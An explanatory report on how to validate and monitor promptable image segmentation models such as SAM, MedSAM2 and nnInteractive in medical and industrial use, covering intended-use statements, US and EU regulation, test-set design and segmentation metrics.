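# Validating and Monitoring Promptable Image Segmentation Models in Medicine and Industry

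## What promptable segmentation models are and where they are used

Image segmentation is the task of marking which parts of an image belong to an object. The result is a mask, the set of pixels (or voxels, the small blocks that make up a 3D scan) that a model or a person assigns to the object. A promptable segmentation model produces a mask for whatever its user indicates with a prompt, which may be a click, a box, a rough mask, an example or a short phrase. Meta released the best-known promptable model, the Segment Anything Model (SAM), in 2023, and several successors and medical adaptations have followed.

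Hospitals and factories usually use a mask to work out something else, such as a volume. For example, if the mask of a liver tumour on a CT scan covers 20,000 voxels, each 0.8 by 0.8 by 2.5 millimetres, the tumour's volume is 32 millilitres. An oncologist may compare that figure with the one from three months earlier to judge whether a drug is working. A small error in the mask can distort this comparison. If the tumour is roughly round and the edge of the mask lies one millimetre too far out all the way round, the volume comes out about 16% too large.

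About half of all cancer patients receive radiotherapy at some point, and software uses the masks to shape the radiation dose. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things that doctors outline: the healthy organs to spare, the visible tumour, and the clinical target volume. Doctors infer the clinical target volume from the tumour's biology, the routes of lymph drainage and the patient's history. Its edge is not visible on the scan, so a model cannot find it from the image alone.

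To measure a crack in a photograph of a metal part, software thins the mask to a line, counts the pixels along it and converts the count to millimetres. It then compares the length with a limit. If the limit is 50 millimetres, a part with a 60 millimetre crack should be rejected. But if the mask has a 5 millimetre gap in the middle, the software finds two cracks of 27.5 millimetres and wrongly accepts the part, even though the mask overlaps the real crack almost completely.

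### How a click becomes a mask

*Segment Anything* (Mintun, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) describes SAM's three components. The image encoder, a large neural network, converts the picture into an embedding, a grid of numbers summarising what is visible at each place. This is the slow step, but it runs only once per image. The prompt encoder converts the user's prompt into numbers that the network can combine with the embedding. A click becomes a position plus a label for "part of the target" or "not part of it", and a box becomes its two opposite corners. The mask decoder, a much smaller network, combines the embedding with the encoded prompt and computes the probability that each location belongs to the target. A cut-off on that probability gives the mask. Once the embedding exists, the prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser, so a user can click,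 look at the result and click again.

A single click is often ambiguous. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, and a network with only one output would average the possible masks into one that fits neither. SAM therefore produces three masks for such a click, typically a whole object, a part of it, and a smaller part within that part. It gives each mask a confidence score, which is the network's estimate of how well the mask overlaps the correct one, made without comparing it to an expert's outline.

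Mintun and colleagues designed SAM to return a valid mask for any prompt. This suits users who have already seen the object they want to segment. It is awkward for inspection, because SAM has no output for "nothing here" and returns a mask even when the user clicks on flawless metal.

Types of prompt differ in how much effort they take and how they fail. *Prompt Engineering in the Segment Anything Model* (Jiang, Li and Cheng, 2025) surveys the options. Points take the least effort, but small changes in their position can change the mask considerably. Boxes constrain the model more, but a box around an irregular or blurred object also includes background. A rough mask provides the most information about shape, but a person or a program has to produce it first.

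### Propagation, phrases and the presence score

SAM treats every image as a separate case. *SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to video by adding a memory. The user prompts the model on one frame, and the model stores a compressed record of that frame and its mask. When it processes the next frame, it combines the new image features with the stored records before decoding. Carrying a mask from the prompted frame to the others in this way is called propagation. The memory holds a limited number of recent frames and, separately, a limited number of prompted frames. If the model loses the object, one click on a later frame is often enough to recover it, because the memory still holds the object's earlier appearance. SAM 2 also has an extra output for whether the object is visible in the current frame, since objects in videos can pass behind others.

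Propagating a mask across frames saves many clicks, but it also spreads mistakes. When a click is ambiguous and no further prompt resolves the ambiguity, SAM 2 propagates only the mask with the highest confidence score, so a wrong mask on the first frame can carry through the whole sequence. The same applies to medical scans, because a model can treat the slices of a CT volume as frames.

With a click, the user selects one object. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) also accepts a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", or a box drawn around one example, and returns a separate mask for every matching object in the image or short video. The user can still click to correct individual masks.

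The model now has to settle two questions, whether the concept occurs in the image and where. Carion and colleagues gave the "whether" to a separate component, the presence head. The detector proposes many candidate objects, and each receives a final score:

score of candidate = P(concept is in the image) × P(candidate matches, given that the concept is in the image)

The presence score is the same for every candidate, so a low value removes all of them. Carion and colleagues counted only predictions with a score above 0.5 in their main tests. If the presence score is 0.4, a candidate with a match probability of 0.95 gets a final score of 0.38 and falls below that cutoff. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) documents concepts, including "transparent object" and "camouflaged object", for which a low presence score can block every detection even though another part of the network responds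 to the right region. An inspector who types "hairline crack" and gets an empty result cannot tell from that result alone whether the part is sound or the prompt failed.

Phrases can also be ambiguous. Carion and colleagues call the task "intrinsically ambiguous", since "mouse" has two meanings and people disagree on whether a mirror includes its frame. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), which announces the family's most recent release, mostly a speedup for video tracking, acknowledges that SAM 3 struggles with specialist terms like "platelet" in medical and scientific images unless someone trains it further on examples. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) argues that skill in placing clicks and boxes for the older models does not carry over directly to SAM 3, whose results depend on how it links words to images.

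### Medical models and their specialist rivals

The alternative to a promptable model is a specialist model, which is trained to segment a fixed list of structures or defects and needs no prompt. TotalSegmentator, for instance, outlines 104 anatomical structures in a CT scan. It builds on nnU-Net, a framework that adjusts a standard network design to each new set of training images. According to Buchner and colleagues, fixed-task tools still dominate routine radiotherapy, together with older software that fits a labelled reference scan onto the patient's. Their drawback is that users cannot add a structure with a prompt. TotalSegmentator's list, for example, has no entry for the patient's tumour.

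Plain SAM does not fill that gap well, because it was trained on ordinary photographs and medical targets often have faint edges. Two adaptations come up most often. *MedSAM2* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a small version of SAM 2 trained further on more than 455,000 pairs of 3D medical images and masks, plus 76,000 video frames. The user draws a box on the middle slice of the target, and the model propagates the resulting mask through the volume in both directions.

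nnInteractive works differently. Isensee, Rokuss and colleagues (2025), in *nnInteractive*, feed the prompts into the network alongside the scan itself, as additional layers of the input, and the network predicts the mask in three dimensions directly. It accepts points, boxes, scribbles and a loose loop around the target that they call a lasso, on a slice in any orientation. Training covered 64,518 volumes from more than 120 public datasets. Isensee and colleagues deliberately left conflicting conventions in the data. Some users want the liver with its tumour, some without, some only the tumour, and the model is supposed to work out which from the user's next prompts.

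These designs differ in how errors spread. In MedSAM2, a poor mask on the prompted slice affects the slices that follow. In nnInteractive, every prompt updates the whole 3D mask, so one correction can alter parts that were already right, as *TriSegAgent* (2026) points out. A user who corrects the mask at the top of a tumour therefore has to check the bottom again.

Newer systems have appeared through 2026. *SAMI3D-DW* (Gong, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive 3D model from the company Deepwise, trained on the company's own scans, which scored above nnInteractive in the paper's tests with simulated clicks. *MedSAM3* (2025) describes a version of SAM 3 trained further on medical images, with phrases of at most three words. VoxTell accepts wording close to that of a radiology report. Buchner and colleagues tested it on their own set of brain scans and found that it outlined metastases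 precisely but did not follow an instruction to add a safety margin, a routine step in radiotherapy.

Industry uses much the same tools. *An unsupervised approach towards promptable defect segmentation in laser-based additive manufacturing* (2023) applied the original SAM to defects in metal printing within months of the model's release. The German research centre DESY offers nnInteractive, a model built mainly on hospital scans, to non-medical users on its computing cluster. DESY's *Segmentation with nnInteractive* shows them how to load a stack of images and click on an object.

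### Labelling, drafting and unseen use

The harm a bad mask can do depends on how the mask is used. One use is labelling, where masks become training or test data for another model. Isensee and colleagues, for example, used SAM and SAM 2 to generate part of nnInteractive's training masks. SAM also helped label its own training set. People first drew masks with SAM's help, then added only the objects it had missed. In the last stage, SAM generated masks without human help from a regular grid of 1,024 points on each image, and automatic filters kept the masks that were confident and stable. This produced 1.1 billion masks on 11 million images. No patient or product depends directly on any one of these masks, but a consistent error can pass into every model trained on them.

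Errors in test data are worse, because a model scores higher by repeating them. Ravi and colleagues labelled the test videos for SAM 2 frame by frame with the older SAM and manual tools, so that SAM 2 would not be used to produce the labels it was tested against.

In drafting, the model proposes a mask and a person corrects it before it is used. In the workflow that Ma and colleagues built for annotating lesions, a person draws a box on the middle slice, corrects the resulting 2D mask, and marks the top and bottom slices of the lesion. The model then propagates the mask between those slices, and the person corrects the 3D result. They report that this reduces manual cost by more than 85%. Drafting is safe only if the person notices the model's errors, and the draft can make them harder to notice. Buchner and colleagues warn that a single firm outline can hide real uncertainty about where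 a target ends and so bias the reviewer. A clinician may accept the edge on the screen even if they would have drawn a different one from scratch.

In some uses, the mask goes straight to a machine or a measurement without anyone looking at it. Jiang and colleagues describe CrackESS, a system in which an object detector draws boxes around suspected cracks and passes them to SAM as prompts. SAM receives no prompt for a crack that the detector misses. The process does not require a person, so if its output is used to decide what to reject, an error in either model goes directly into that decision.

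These uses overlap. A busy department that approves drafts without looking at them is effectively using them unseen. AI agents are also replacing people in placing the prompts. In *nnInteractive Agent* (2026), general-purpose agents prompt nnInteractive, with instructions to work autonomously because no human will answer questions during the run.

### Why generality complicates oversight

TotalSegmentator can be checked by testing each of the 104 structures on its list, whereas a promptable model has no such list. Mintun and colleagues present this as a strength, since users can apply the model to "tasks unknown at the time of model design". It is also a serious problem for oversight, because the maker cannot test or warn against a use that nobody has thought of yet. The benchmark for SAM 3 contains 207,000 different phrases, but these are only a sample, because the model accepts any simple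 noun phrase for something visible.

Mintun and colleagues evaluated SAM on 23 datasets, and a model that copes with 23 kinds of image will probably cope tolerably with another. This is a fair reason to try SAM on a new task, but it doesn't establish the error rate for that task. Results do not transfer reliably even between neighbouring structures in the same scan. Buchner and colleagues cite a comparison on pelvic MRI in which MedSAM, an earlier medical version of SAM, performed moderately worse than nnU-Net on compact organs such as the bladder and largely failed on structures with separate left and right parts.

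It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model works for a specific task, which the hospital or manufacturer usually creates by choosing what to prompt for. Validation means gathering evidence, before use begins, that a model's masks are good enough for one stated purpose. That evidence applies to the specific combination tested: the model version, the kind of prompt, the users, the images and the use of the mask. For example, a good result when a radiologist corrects the model's drafts of liver tumours is little evidence that the same model can measure those tumours when no one checks its masks.

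Monitoring means continuing to check, during use, that the evidence still applies. It can stop applying even if the model stays the same, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, a factory changes its lighting, or new staff place their clicks differently. The model can also change. Meta offers SAM 3.1 as a "drop-in replacement" for SAM 3. The new version connects to other software in the same way, but test results for the old version do not automatically hold for it. *MEOW* (2026) describes an interactive 3D system that learns new structures from its own predictions while people use it, so earlier test results may not apply to the current model.

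Monitoring is easiest when the model drafts masks for people to correct, because each correction shows what the model got wrong, provided the software saves it. When masks are used without anyone looking at them, there are no corrections, so someone has to check a sample by hand to catch errors before they lead to a wrong dose or a cracked part in service.

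## Defining the intended use and finding the rules that apply

Before anyone can test a promptable model, someone has to write down what it is for. Regulators call this statement the intended use. For a promptable model, it needs to specify the target, the type of image, the prompts the user may give, who the user is, how the user must check the mask, and what happens to the mask afterwards.

A company could describe its product like this:

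> The software segments structures of interest in medical images to support healthcare professionals.

This is useless, because no test could prove it wrong. Nobody can tell which scans belong in the test, and if the model does badly on the pancreas, the company can reply that it does well on the liver. Compare a statement for an imaginary product that tracks liver tumours:

> The software measures the volume of liver metastases at least 10 millimetres across on contrast-enhanced CT scans of adults, with slices no thicker than 3 millimetres. A radiologist draws one box around the tumour on the slice where it looks largest, and may add up to five correcting clicks. The software accepts no other prompts. The radiologist checks the mask on every slice and corrects it before the software calculates the volume. An oncologist compares the volume with that from an earlier scan. The software is not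 for finding tumours, planning radiotherapy or measuring tumours in patients who have had part of the liver removed.

Each sentence here determines part of the test, which must use boxes drawn by radiologists, allow at most five clicks, and include enough tumours close to the minimum size. Small tumours matter because the same error changes their volume by a larger percentage. The one-millimetre error that adds about 16% to the volume of a tumour four centimetres across adds 73% to that of a tumour one centimetre across. A company that calculates this might decide to raise the minimum size.

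A factory needs the same six parts. It would name the part and the alloy, the camera and lighting, the shortest crack that matters, who or what places the prompts, and whether an inspector looks at the mask before the line rejects a part. (ENIQ, the European network for qualifying nuclear inspections, sorts machine learning into four cases of use.)

A model can be used outside its written limits. The liver product, for example, would outline a kidney if someone drew a box around one. The company can enforce some limits in software, such as by reading the slice thickness from the scan file, leaving out the text field for phrases, or withholding the volume until the radiologist has scrolled through every slice. Nothing in the scan file shows whether the radiologist has drawn the box around a harmless cyst, so that limit depends on training and checking.

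### Clearance in the United States

A company that wants to sell segmentation software for patient care in the United States usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the device law. The company must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market, rather than prove from scratch that the product is safe and effective. The two devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new kind of safety question and the company has data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

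Clearance covers only the indications for use, meaning the patients, images and purposes that the company listed. This restricts the company more than the doctor, since American law generally lets doctors use a legally marketed device for other purposes. A hospital that does so cannot rely on the company's evidence for that use.

IRISeg, which the FDA (2025) cleared in December 2025, is a good example of a bounded product. Made by the surgical robot company Intuitive Surgical, it helps users turn scans into 3D models that surgeons look at before and during an operation. A neural network outlines the kidney tissue, artery, vein and urine-collecting system on CT. IRISeg is not promptable, because the network runs without clicks or boxes, but Intuitive has built human correction into the product in a way that a promptable model could copy.

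Intuitive describes the network's output as "an initial estimate of the segmentation" and says the user "must" update it with the manual tools. A clinician then has to review the finished file, which is for visual, non-diagnostic use. The network works only on contrast-enhanced scans of adults, with slices no thicker than 3 millimetres. It doesn't outline kidney masses, which are often the reason for the operation, so the user has to draw them by hand.

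Under these limits, if the network merges the artery with the vein, the user is supposed to correct the draft. Hospital staff who accept drafts without checking them are using IRISeg outside its stated workflow. But Intuitive's public summary does not report how many of the network's errors users catch. It mentions usability testing and reports that every test met its acceptance criteria, but it does not list those criteria.

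The summary has no Dice score for the network either, because Intuitive relied on the tests from its application for the previous version of IRISeg. That version, which the FDA cleared in December 2024, was the predicate for this one. The new version adds MR scans, which users segment entirely by hand, and leaves the network unchanged. Reusing the earlier tests is reasonable for a frozen version, one whose weights and settings stay the same, but a company that replaced SAM 3 with SAM 3.1 inside its product could not make the same argument.

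### Clicks and lines in cleared products

The FDA has already cleared software that segments images from a user's prompt. Innolitics' *Synapse PACS (7.5)* reproduces the agency's summary for a Fujifilm system, cleared in June 2025, that hospitals use to store and view images. The user draws a line across a lesion on a CT or MRI scan, and the software outlines the lesion. The intended use lists only "regional segmentation", with no organ or disease, and the typical users range from radiologists to nurses. Fujifilm gave no new accuracy figure for this tool because it had taken the algorithm unchanged from an earlier cleared product. It tested an improved bone-removal algorithm on scans from 72 patients, where the mean Dice score was 0.959 against a preset pass mark of 0.951.

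DeepLook's DL Precise is an even broader example. According to The ICE Community, this FDA-cleared tool outlines and measures a suspicious object after one click, on images from any type of medical scanner. It uses deterministic algorithms, not AI.

So the FDA does not always require a named organ. A company could try to use one of these products as the predicate for a promptable neural network. The intended uses might match, but the company would probably have a harder time showing that the technologies are comparable, because a trained network's performance on one organ does not reliably predict its performance on another.

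A narrower intended use gives a buyer more specific information about performance. AuntMinnie's *Cercare Medical gets FDA clearance for brain tumor segmentation AI* describes a module that segments only brain tumours on standard MRI. The company reports a Dice score of 0.82 across 100 patients, and because the module has one fixed target, a hospital knows exactly which task that score describes.

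### Foundation models in the FDA's records

SAM is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. It is hard to find out which cleared devices contain one. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, identifies 14 cleared devices that use, or probably use, a foundation model or related methods. It counts only two FDA summaries that used the term "foundation model" as of May 1, 2026.

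Both devices belong to the Israeli company Aidoc. They flag CT scans with urgent findings so that a radiologist reads them sooner, but they don't draw masks. The FDA cleared the first, K252970, on January 7, 2026, for eleven findings, including appendicitis and liver injury (FDA, 2026). It cleared the second, K253578, on March 26 for four more (FDA, 2026). For both devices, Aidoc further trained a foundation model for the listed findings and then locked it. The software accepts only scans whose file data match preset criteria.

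For the second device, Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 scans. It had decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the area under the curve had to exceed 0.95. The area under the curve measures how well a model's scores separate scans with a finding from scans without it, and 1 is perfect. A general model could become a testable product this way because Aidoc fixed the list of findings.

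There has been at least one later case. In September 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which helps radiologists detect and locate abnormalities such as lung nodules. The company describes the software as built on a foundation model.

No cleared product appears to be openly built on a promptable segmentation model such as SAM, MedSAM2 or nnInteractive. An undisclosed one may exist, because companies often describe their technology in general terms. For example, Innolitics found only "deep learning" language in the summary for Aidoc's earlier tool for tears in the aorta, but Aidoc describes the same tool in both 2026 summaries as fine-tuned from a foundation model.

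In its public list, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA promises to "explore methods to identify and tag" devices that incorporate foundation models. Carey (2025), in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, traces this promise to the update of July 10, 2025. Innolitics still described the tags as planned in May 2026. The FDA says the tags are meant to help people recognise functions based on large language models, so a model that responds only to clicks might not get one. The agency also encourages, but does not require, companies to include the relevant information in their public summaries.

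In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with comments open until October 19. A model that draws masks may not count as generative AI, but the paper also covers foundation models, and several of its concerns apply to promptable segmentation. These include uncertainty about the bounds of a device's intended use and limited insight into third-party models, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is considering benchmarks as part of its review because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test.

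The FDA also asked how companies should detect changes in a foundation model that someone else maintains. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), one option is to handle such changes under a plan the agency approves in advance. Another idea is for the model's developer to submit a confidential file that the FDA could consult when reviewing products built on the model. Open weights make changes easier to manage, since a company can keep its own copy of the model and decide when to replace it. They help less with giving the FDA the information it needs, because the weights do not reveal everything about the training data.

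The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, so nothing in it is binding yet.

### The European rules and their dates

In the European Union, up to three laws can apply to one model, and which ones apply depends largely on its intended use. The Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose. The label, instructions and advertising count as evidence of that purpose, so a product sold as a "research tool" but advertised for measuring patients' tumours still falls under the regulation.

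Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls into class IIa, the second-lowest of the main risk classes, or into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. A notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a national authority, has to assess any product in class IIa or above before sale. Software that outlines tumours for radiotherapy would normally need this assessment.

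The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and evidence of accuracy. An AI system is high-risk when it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment under laws such as the Medical Device Regulation. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* warns that the AI in a regulated product can be high-risk because of its realistic failure modes as well as its stated purpose. A company therefore has to consider what happens when its model draws a wrong mask.

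An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed these duties and set fixed new dates. For AI in products such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

The AI Act also has separate rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate language, images or video as a criterion for these models. SAM produces masks, so Meta probably has no duties for it under those rules. The obligations for high-risk systems would fall on whoever turns SAM into one.

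The Machinery Regulation applies to industrial models only in some roles. A model that outlines a worker's hand so that a press can stop in time performs a safety function, because its failure can injure someone. Detecting cracks in finished parts is usually not a safety function, because a failure lets a bad part through without making the machine itself dangerous. The regulation requires an outside assessment for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. That phrase does not obviously fit a frozen model, so a machine builder would need advice on whether the requirement applies.

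It is less clear how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation now interact. The industry federation FEDIL lists machinery among the products with the August 2028 date. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, a weaker source, describes a political deal in May 2026 that AI in machinery should not be regulated under both laws at once. The final text amends the Machinery Regulation, so a machine builder should check that text before relying on either summary.

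| EU law | Applies from | What it covers here |
|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | May 26, 2021 | Software with a medical purpose |
| New Product Liability Directive | December 9, 2026 | Harm from defective products, including software, sold after that date |
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | Models that perform a safety function in a machine |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk uses | December 2, 2027 | Listed uses such as recruitment and critical infrastructure |
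| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 | Medical devices and other listed products |

### Who answers for a downloaded model

Anyone can download the weights of SAM or nnInteractive and run them on a hospital or factory computer, but the developers have promised very little. Meta published SAM and SAM 2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the software without warranty. Isensee and colleagues released the original nnInteractive weights under a licence that forbids commercial use, so a company would need separate permission before building a product on them.

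A company that builds a medical product on open weights is the manufacturer and has to supply the evidence. The FDA's idea of a confidential file would not change this, because the file would not authorise the model for any use and the company selling the device would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

A hospital may set up the model for its own patients instead of buying a product from a company. The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets hospitals make and use their own devices without involving a notified body if they meet certain conditions. The hospital must meet the regulation's general safety requirements, run a quality management system, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It must also review experience from clinical use and correct problems, and it may not pass the device on to another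 legal entity. A hospital that adapts nnInteractive to outline a rare tumour might meet these conditions, but one that uses it to avoid paying for a commercial liver-outlining tool probably would not.

US rules are less settled. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has called on Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* summarises his view that these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Until Congress acts, a hospital that uses downloaded weights in patient care should assume it alone will have to defend that decision.

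A factory that uses a model to inspect its products remains responsible for them. If a cracked part injures someone, the factory cannot avoid liability by blaming a free model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion covers a release by a company like Meta, but the factory is liable either way because the defective part is its product. If the factory instead adds the model to a machine's safety system, it may take on the machine manufacturer's duties for that change.

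The riskiest case is probably informal use, where a radiologist installs a model for research, finds that it works well, and starts using the volumes it measures in treatment decisions. Nobody has written an intended use, and the hospital may not know that it has taken on a manufacturer's role. A simple register would catch many such cases if staff had to make an entry before a mask could influence a patient's care or the release of a manufactured part. Each entry needs to include the exact version of the weights, the licence, the intended use, and the name of someone with the authority to switch the model off.

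## Building the test set and choosing the measures

Once the intended use is on paper, the test follows in a fixed order:

1. Sample images from the sites and machines where the model will run.
2. Split them by patient or production batch, so that nothing used to set up the model ends up in the test.
3. Have several experts draw reference masks, the masks that count as correct.
4. Measure how far the experts disagree.
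5. Fix the acceptance criterion, the result that will count as a pass.
6. Run the test once.

A company that looks at its results before step five can nearly always find some measure or patient group on which its model does well.

### Sampling and splitting

For the imaginary product that measures liver metastases, a good sample would be every eligible patient scanned over several months at each hospital, including those with blurred scans. Tumours close to the 10 millimetre minimum may be scarce, so the tester can add more of them and report their results separately. A factory's sample needs sound parts as well as cracked ones, because only sound parts can reveal false calls, which are reports of a defect where there is none.

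A test set can be large overall but include too few images from some scanners or institutions. In March 2026 the FDA cleared a new version of Contour ProtégéAI+, MIM Software's program for outlining organs for radiotherapy. MIM tested it on 189 images from seven institutions, but only nine of them (4.8%) came from Philips scanners. If Dice scores vary from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 0.15, an average over 100 scans is accurate to within about 0.03, but an average over nine scans is accurate only to within about 0.12. All the brain MR scans came from one institution, so the test did not measure how the brain model performs elsewhere.

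When a hospital adapts a model or tunes its settings, all of a patient's scans belong on the same side of the split between tuning and test data. Neighbouring slices of a CT scan are almost identical, so if one is used for tuning and the next for testing, a good score may only reflect that the model was tuned on the same patient. Parts from one production batch also belong together, because they share material, tool wear and lighting. Splitting by hospital is stricter still and tests how well the model works at a new site.

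The grouping also affects the statistics, because 300 slices from ten patients are much closer to ten observations than to 300. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) recommends calculating a score for each image first, then taking any grouping of images into account when averaging. A consortium of 73 experts agreed on the paper's recommendations through repeated surveys and workshops.

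### Why public benchmarks mislead

Public benchmarks are free and come with reference masks, but promptable models are often trained on the same collections. *MedicoSAM* (Archit, Freckmann and Pape, 2025) describes how the developers of MedSAM gathered 1.5 million masks from published data, and those of SAM-Med2D about 20 million. A model trained on a benchmark's images can score well by memorizing them. Excluding the official test portion from training helps only partly, since the rest of the dataset may come from the same scanners and annotators. The model can learn the annotators' habits, such as how far out they draw an edge, and so score better than it would at another hospital.

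Archit and colleagues tested their model on 16 datasets that it had not trained on, which protects its score from contamination. However, the models they compared it with may have trained on those images, so a comparison on public data can favour whichever model trained on more of the test set.

The simplest way to ensure that a model has not trained on its test scans is to use scans made after the developer released the weights. The tester must then keep those scans private, or the next model may train on them. SAM-Med2D's dataset similarly includes a private test set of 920,000 images and 4 million masks.

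The drawback of a private test is that outsiders cannot rerun it, spot mistakes in its reference masks or try a competing model on the same images. The tester can reduce this problem by publishing the sampling rules, the drawing instructions and the score for every case. An independent body could also hold the images and run any model that a developer submits. For a hospital choosing a model for its own patients, I think a private local test is clearly better than a public benchmark score because it measures how well the model works on those patients' images.

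### Drawing the reference masks

At least three experts should outline each target without seeing the model's mask or one another's outlines. They need written instructions, because much of their disagreement comes from unsettled questions, such as whether a tumour includes the dead tissue at its centre or whether a crack includes the discoloured metal beside it.

Correcting the model's own drafts would be quicker but would inflate its scores, a problem that Ravi and colleagues avoided with SAM 2's test videos. *AI generated annotations for Breast, Brain, Liver, Lungs, and Prostate cancer collections* describes AI masks for public cancer scans. Radiologists evaluated and corrected 10% of the masks. This is a sensible check on a large collection, but its Dice scores are probably higher than the same masks would get against outlines drawn from scratch.

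MIM Software prepared the references for its 2026 test in two ways. Some were unedited outlines from patients' treatment plans. For others, a dosimetrist (a specialist who plans radiation doses) drew the outline, then a team of dosimetrists and finally a radiation oncologist reviewed it. This review catches mistakes, but it produces only one mask per scan, so it can't be used to measure how much experts disagree.

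To measure how closely the experts agree, the tester scores each expert's masks against every other expert's, using the same measures as for the model and scoring small and large targets separately. If the experts also redraw some scans a few weeks later, the tester can see how much of the disagreement comes from individual experts being inconsistent.

The tester then has to decide how to use the three experts' masks as a reference. A majority vote keeps each voxel that at least two experts marked. This gives a single mask but discards information about where the edge is uncertain. The tester can instead score the model against each expert in turn and report the spread of scores. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein et al.) does not cover references from several observers, so it does not settle the choice.

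### Four measures and their blind spots

Call the reference mask R and the model's mask M. The two common overlap measures are:

Dice = 2 × |R ∩ M| / (|R| + |M|)

IoU = |R ∩ M| / |R ∪ M|

Here |R| is the number of voxels in R, R ∩ M contains the voxels in both masks, and R ∪ M contains those in either. Both scores run from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical masks. Each can be calculated from the other, since Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). *Advancing standards in biomedical image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and Maier-Hein, 2025) points out that reporting both therefore adds no information.

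Overlap measures don't account for where the errors are. A hundred missing voxels spread thinly around a tumour lower the score as much as a hundred missing from one notch next to the spinal cord. Overlap measures also penalise a mask that is too large less than one that is too small by the same margin. On a sphere with a radius of 5 voxels, a mask one voxel too large all round has a Dice score of 0.73, and a mask one voxel too small has a score of 0.68.

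Boundary measures compare the surfaces of the masks. Normalised surface Dice (NSD), also called normalised surface distance, is the share of the two surfaces that lies within a chosen tolerance of the other:

NSD = (area of R's surface within the tolerance of M's + area of M's surface within the tolerance of R's) / (total area of both surfaces)

The NSD tolerance allows for small differences of the kind also found between experts. Beyond the tolerance, a surface point that is two millimetres out counts the same as one that is twenty millimetres out. A badly chosen tolerance can make the score meaningless. For example, if the object is a sphere with a radius of 5 voxels and the tolerance is 2 voxels, a mask with a radius of 3 voxels gets a perfect NSD, although it contains only 22% of the sphere's volume. *Segment anything in medical images*, the paper that introduced MedSAM, reports both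 Dice and NSD, with the tolerance set at 2.

HD95 is a distance, so lower is better:

HD95 = the larger of (95th percentile of distances from R's surface to M's) and (95th percentile of distances from M's surface to R's)

HD95 ignores the largest 5% of distances from each surface. This keeps one stray voxel from dominating the score, but it can also hide a narrow spike that reaches into a neighbouring organ. Measuring in both directions matters because a model can outline the tumour correctly and add a false blob elsewhere. Every point on R's surface is then still close to M's, and only the distances from M to R expose the blob. The paper on AI annotations for cancer collections describes HD95 in one direction only, so readers comparing published figures have to check which version each one uses.

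Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024) warn in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* that programs extract the boundary of a mask in different ways, which changes the distances calculated from it. So a tester should name the exact code as well as the measure.

If a mask is one voxel too small all round, Dice falls much more for a small object than for a large one. For a sphere with a radius of 5 voxels, the mask has a radius of 4. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so Dice = 2 × 4³ / (4³ + 5³) = 128/189, or about 0.68. For a sphere with a radius of 50 voxels, Dice is about 0.97.

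| Radius of target | Dice | IoU | NSD (tolerance 1 voxel) | HD95 | Error in volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 voxels | 0.68 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1 voxel | −49% |
| 50 voxels | 0.97 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 voxel | −6% |

The edge is equally accurate on the small mask and the large one. A pass mark of 0.9 Dice would reject the small mask but accept the large one, along with much worse edges on large targets. A pass mark of 0.65 would accept a poor outline of a liver. No single Dice pass mark works for all targets. Boundary measures are not enough on their own either, because they give the same score to a volume that is 6% wrong and one that is 49% wrong.

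### Matching the measure to the task

Maier-Hein and colleagues choose measures to fit the task. The tester first describes the task in a "problem fingerprint", which covers how large the targets are, whether the edge or the volume matters most, whether targets can touch, and how noisy the references are. For most segmentation tasks, this leads to one overlap measure and one boundary measure, with NSD as the default boundary measure when the references are imprecise. Maier-Hein and colleagues add a volume measure if volume matters, and they recommend confidence intervals for every measure.

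For targets only a few voxels across, they advise treating the task as detection and first counting how many targets the model found and how many it falsely reported. If outlines also matter, the tester scores them separately for the targets the model found. For a patient with one large metastasis and three tiny ones, the overall Dice score can be excellent even if the model misses all the tiny ones.

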